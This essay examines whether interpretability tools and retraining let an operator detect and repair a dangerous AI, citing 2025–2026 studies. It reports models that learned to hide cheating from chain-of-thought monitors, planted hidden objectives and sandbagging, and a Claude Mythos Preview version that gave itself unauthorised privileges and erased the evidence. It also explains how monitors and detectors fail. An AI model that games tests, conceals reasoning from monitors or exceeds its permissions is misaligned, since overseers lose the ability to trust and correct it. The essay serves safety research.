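In Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky objected that even if better transparency revealed an AI's lethal plans, it wouldn't give anyone a way to change them. Shah replied that people could retrain the AI on inputs that made it misbehave. He expected Yudkowsky to call this "playing tricks with loss functions", meaning adjusting how training scores the AI.

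The junction agent shows what Shah has in mind. Trainers who can read its two numbers see that habit outweighs the door, so they move the door to the left. Three rewarded left turns then cut the rate of wrong turns from 88% to 19%. The trainers use the numbers to choose the right training and never edit them by hand. For this agent the right training exists and is harmless, but Yudkowsky knows of no such training for a pivotal act.

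An operator who sees a warning sign has two obvious choices, and both are bad. Stopping for good leaves the pivotal act to someone less careful, and training the sign away may leave the underlying problem in place. When Yudkowsky described a company that could only make a warning sign go away, Shah guessed that the trouble would be office politics and how easy it is to patch a system until it looks fixed. Yudkowsky replied that even a company that knew its patches only hid the problem could do nothing but wait for someone else to destroy the world.

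Shah agreed that people would be in trouble if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky thinks and nobody had already arranged a way to avoid racing, but he doesn't accept that it is that hard. So the dilemma depends largely on how often retraining corrects the cause of a warning sign rather than only removing the sign.

### What happened when Google penalised the sign

Google's models, like most current ones, write out their reasoning before they answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected this reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common.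 When the model cheated, it failed to mention it 11.2% of the time at the start of the run and 36.4% of the time by the end.

If the signs in the solutions measure cheating fairly, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored only the model's words would have thought that cheating had more than halved.

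The run was small, and Google didn't use it for a production model. But Google could compare it with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty taught the first model not to mention it. The first model could avoid the penalty by cheating less or by writing less about cheating, and the second was evidently easier to learn. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

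This mistake is easy to make, though an extremely careful operator would presumably avoid it. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought, a model's written reasoning) describes an error that exposed about 8% of this reasoning to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. A smaller error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

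More encouragingly, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. After Google's accident, any such result raises the question of whether the testers looked for cheating in the work or in the reasoning.

A clean result from a detector is weaker evidence of safety if the AI was retrained to produce it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is dangerous, and the operator has a detector that catches 90% of dangerous AIs and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. If the detector is silent on the first test, the chance of danger falls to about 1%. If it goes off, the chance rises to 67%. Suppose the operator then retrains the AI until the detector is silent, and this fixes a dangerous AI half the time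 and only hides the sign the other half. The chance of danger is now 33%, almost thirty times as high as if the detector had been silent on the first test.

The operator can recover much of the loss by keeping a separate detector out of the training. If it is as good as the original and its errors are independent, a negative result from it lowers the 33% to 5%. But this works properly only once, because an operator who retrains every time the reserve detector flags the AI will end up training against that detector too.

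### Searching for a planted aim

Researchers can test how well people detect hidden aims by planting one in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and had four teams investigate without knowing what it was. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2026 study, investigators without access to the models' internals couldn't identify which models were deliberately doing badly in tests.

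Three out of four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but the game tested only one aim in one model, and the same people can't play it again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They took copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. For example, some copies secretly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and others encouraged users to become emotionally attached to them. They trained each copy on either documents describing its behaviour or demonstrations of it, then used either a milder or a tougher method to train it not to confess.

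The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each copy, wrote up to 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) and then made ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't look inside the model. This tool had another AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, because the model's output was more likely to reveal what the agent was looking for there.

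Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped much less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table gives the average change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with conversation alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Milder training against confessing | Tougher training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 | −3.5 |
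| Demonstrations of it | +0.9 | −3.8 |

So these tools helped where the job was easiest and got in the way where it was hardest. One problem was that an intervention meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. With that tool, the agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time.

Another problem was that the agent didn't always recognise a good clue. Some copies faked solutions to impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into features people can often interpret, turned up a feature for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. On a different copy, the same tool made a big difference. It pointed towards AI regulation, and the agent uncovered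 the copy's bias against it in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. (The best black-box tools managed 15.)

A stronger investigator would probably use such clues better. But Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to investigate than a real one, because narrow training of this kind changes only a small part of a model. An aim that grew gradually over a long training run could be spread much more widely through the model, as Soares expects.

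The operator could also repeat the search. On the hardest kind of model, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. If attempts were independent, sixteen of them would include the right answer 98% of the time. But the right answer would be one of 160 guesses, and the operator, unlike the researchers, wouldn't know which. The operator would have to test each guess separately, and couldn't test the most important ones, which are about what the AI would do during the real act.

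### Turning activations into sentences

The most promising recent way to read an AI's internals produces plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One receives the list of a network's activations at some point in a text and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to work out the original numbers. If the original list is *a* and the reconstruction is *â*, training reduces the average of

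‖*a* − *â*‖²

The descriptions are poor at first. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that they become more informative as the reconstructions improve, because the second model uses only the descriptions to produce them.

Anthropic already uses the method before it releases models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes two cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found moments when the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself privileges it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions of its activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. This is the kind of information the operator lacks, and researchers got it without having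 to find a goal slot.

Bazzani and Mossing then measured how reliable such descriptions are, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked it to judge when a book was written, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was, giving it either a passage of the text or descriptions of its own activations. It usually did better with the descriptions, so the activations evidently contained knowledge that the model didn't use when asked directly.

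The method did less well on a test closer to the operator's problem. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark indicated a wrong option, and the descriptions had to show whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Further training and better designs improved most scores but not this one. Other researchers have found that several ways of reading activations, including this one, are no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. If so, the operator would struggle to learn from activations what the AI would do if the trial were real, which is what the operator mainly wants to know.

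The descriptions also contain many false statements. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number with a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge also only works for claims it can check, such as what the text is about, and it can't check whether the AI hopes to escape notice.

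Another problem is that describing the activations at every token of a long transcript takes too much compute. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average takes less. This works well for a sign that is present throughout, such as a model's awareness that it is making up records. But in an average over 256 positions, a sign that appears at only one of them has a weight of 1/256, so a brief thought about whether the operator is watching could easily be lost.

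Other methods look more directly at what the AI is trying to do. *PRISM* (2026) trains an interpreter to turn a model's activations into a list of the instructions, prohibitions and subgoals the model represents as it writes. The operator could use this list to see whether the AI had added a subgoal nobody asked for. But a system that wanted to take over the world and one that wanted to help could both be working on the same enzyme, so an AI's current subgoals may reveal little about what it would favour once nobody could stop it.

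These readers are also trained networks, and their reports can leave things out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied readers that failed to report a model's secret word. A simple probe could still find the word inside the reader, so the reader had detected it but not reported it. An operator who trusted such a reader would take the lack of a report as evidence that there was nothing to find.

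### Why silence proves so little

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out the mechanisms inside neural networks, calls false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of this research. In its example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no mechanism for deception. If such a mechanism existed and was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, the team would have a 70% chance of missing it. In practice, nobody knows what percentage they have examined.

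Even a thorough explanation of a network can turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, researchers published an account of how neural networks learn a type of algebra. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third group showed that both accounts had left things out. These networks were tiny and did one mathematical task, and nothing in their training rewarded hiding how they worked. Barez and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with published methods.

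Some hidden behaviour can be detected. The survey describes models trained to misbehave only when they met a secret trigger. They passed ordinary tests, but researchers could detect the behaviour from the models' activations. However, the researchers knew what to look for, unlike the operator.

### Changing the AI from inside

The simplest way to change behaviour through the internals is a steering vector. People collect pairs of texts, one showing the behaviour they want and one showing the opposite, and record the model's activations on each. They average the differences and add the result to the model's activations while it works:

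*v* = average of (*a*₊ − *a*₋)

*a*′ = *a* + *αv*

Here *a*₊ and *a*₋ are the activations for the two texts in a pair, and *α* sets the strength of the push. The push can make a model less inclined to flatter or more inclined to be honest. It doesn't require a goal slot, because it moves the whole system in one direction, and the operator doesn't need to know where the tendency comes from.

Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on tasks related to, but different from, the ones they came from. A vector that has stopped working also raises no error, so an operator who had steered the AI towards caution on the mouse might not notice that the steering no longer had any effect on the human scanner.

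People can also edit what a model has learned. One method finds the part of a network that stores a particular fact and changes the numbers there. Early versions damaged the model's other abilities, but newer ones do much less damage. This is progress at changing something whose location is known. But a fact such as a password is much easier to target than a preference, which may have no single location, and people would still have to work out what the AI ought to value.

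A different approach is to look for the cause of a preference in the training process. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common, so that developers can remove the pressure that produces a bad trait instead of suppressing its signs afterwards. If this works on large systems, it would be the repair that Shah's side of the argument needs, and it wouldn't matter much whether Soares is right about tangled minds. Google's developers could repair their run because they knew the penalty had reached the reasoning. An operator with a record of every pressure in training would have a much better chance of finding the next such mistake.

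### What the operator could use now

Present methods would help this operator most in detecting an AI that behaves well only in trials, which more trials can't do. In the earlier example, a thousand clean trials left a 14% chance that the AI was of this kind. Suppose the operator also reads the AI's activations during the trials, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, and would spot such an AI half the time, with no false alarms. If the readings show nothing, the chance falls to about 8%, so even a method that misses half of these AIs is worth using.

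Still, 8% is more than 25,000 times Compton's limit for the first atomic test. The assumption that the reader catches half of such AIs is also a guess. Nobody has measured that share for AIs capable of a pivotal act, and results from much weaker models give little reason to assume a higher figure. So the operator could use these methods to reject an AI, to choose between two versions or to decide what to retrain, but not to certify that an AI is safe to use.

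If the readings did show something, the operator would know to stop, which they could not have learned from any number of clean trials. They could then look for the cause in the training record, change the training, and check the new version with a reader they had kept in reserve. With an eleven-week lead, they might have time to do this once or twice.
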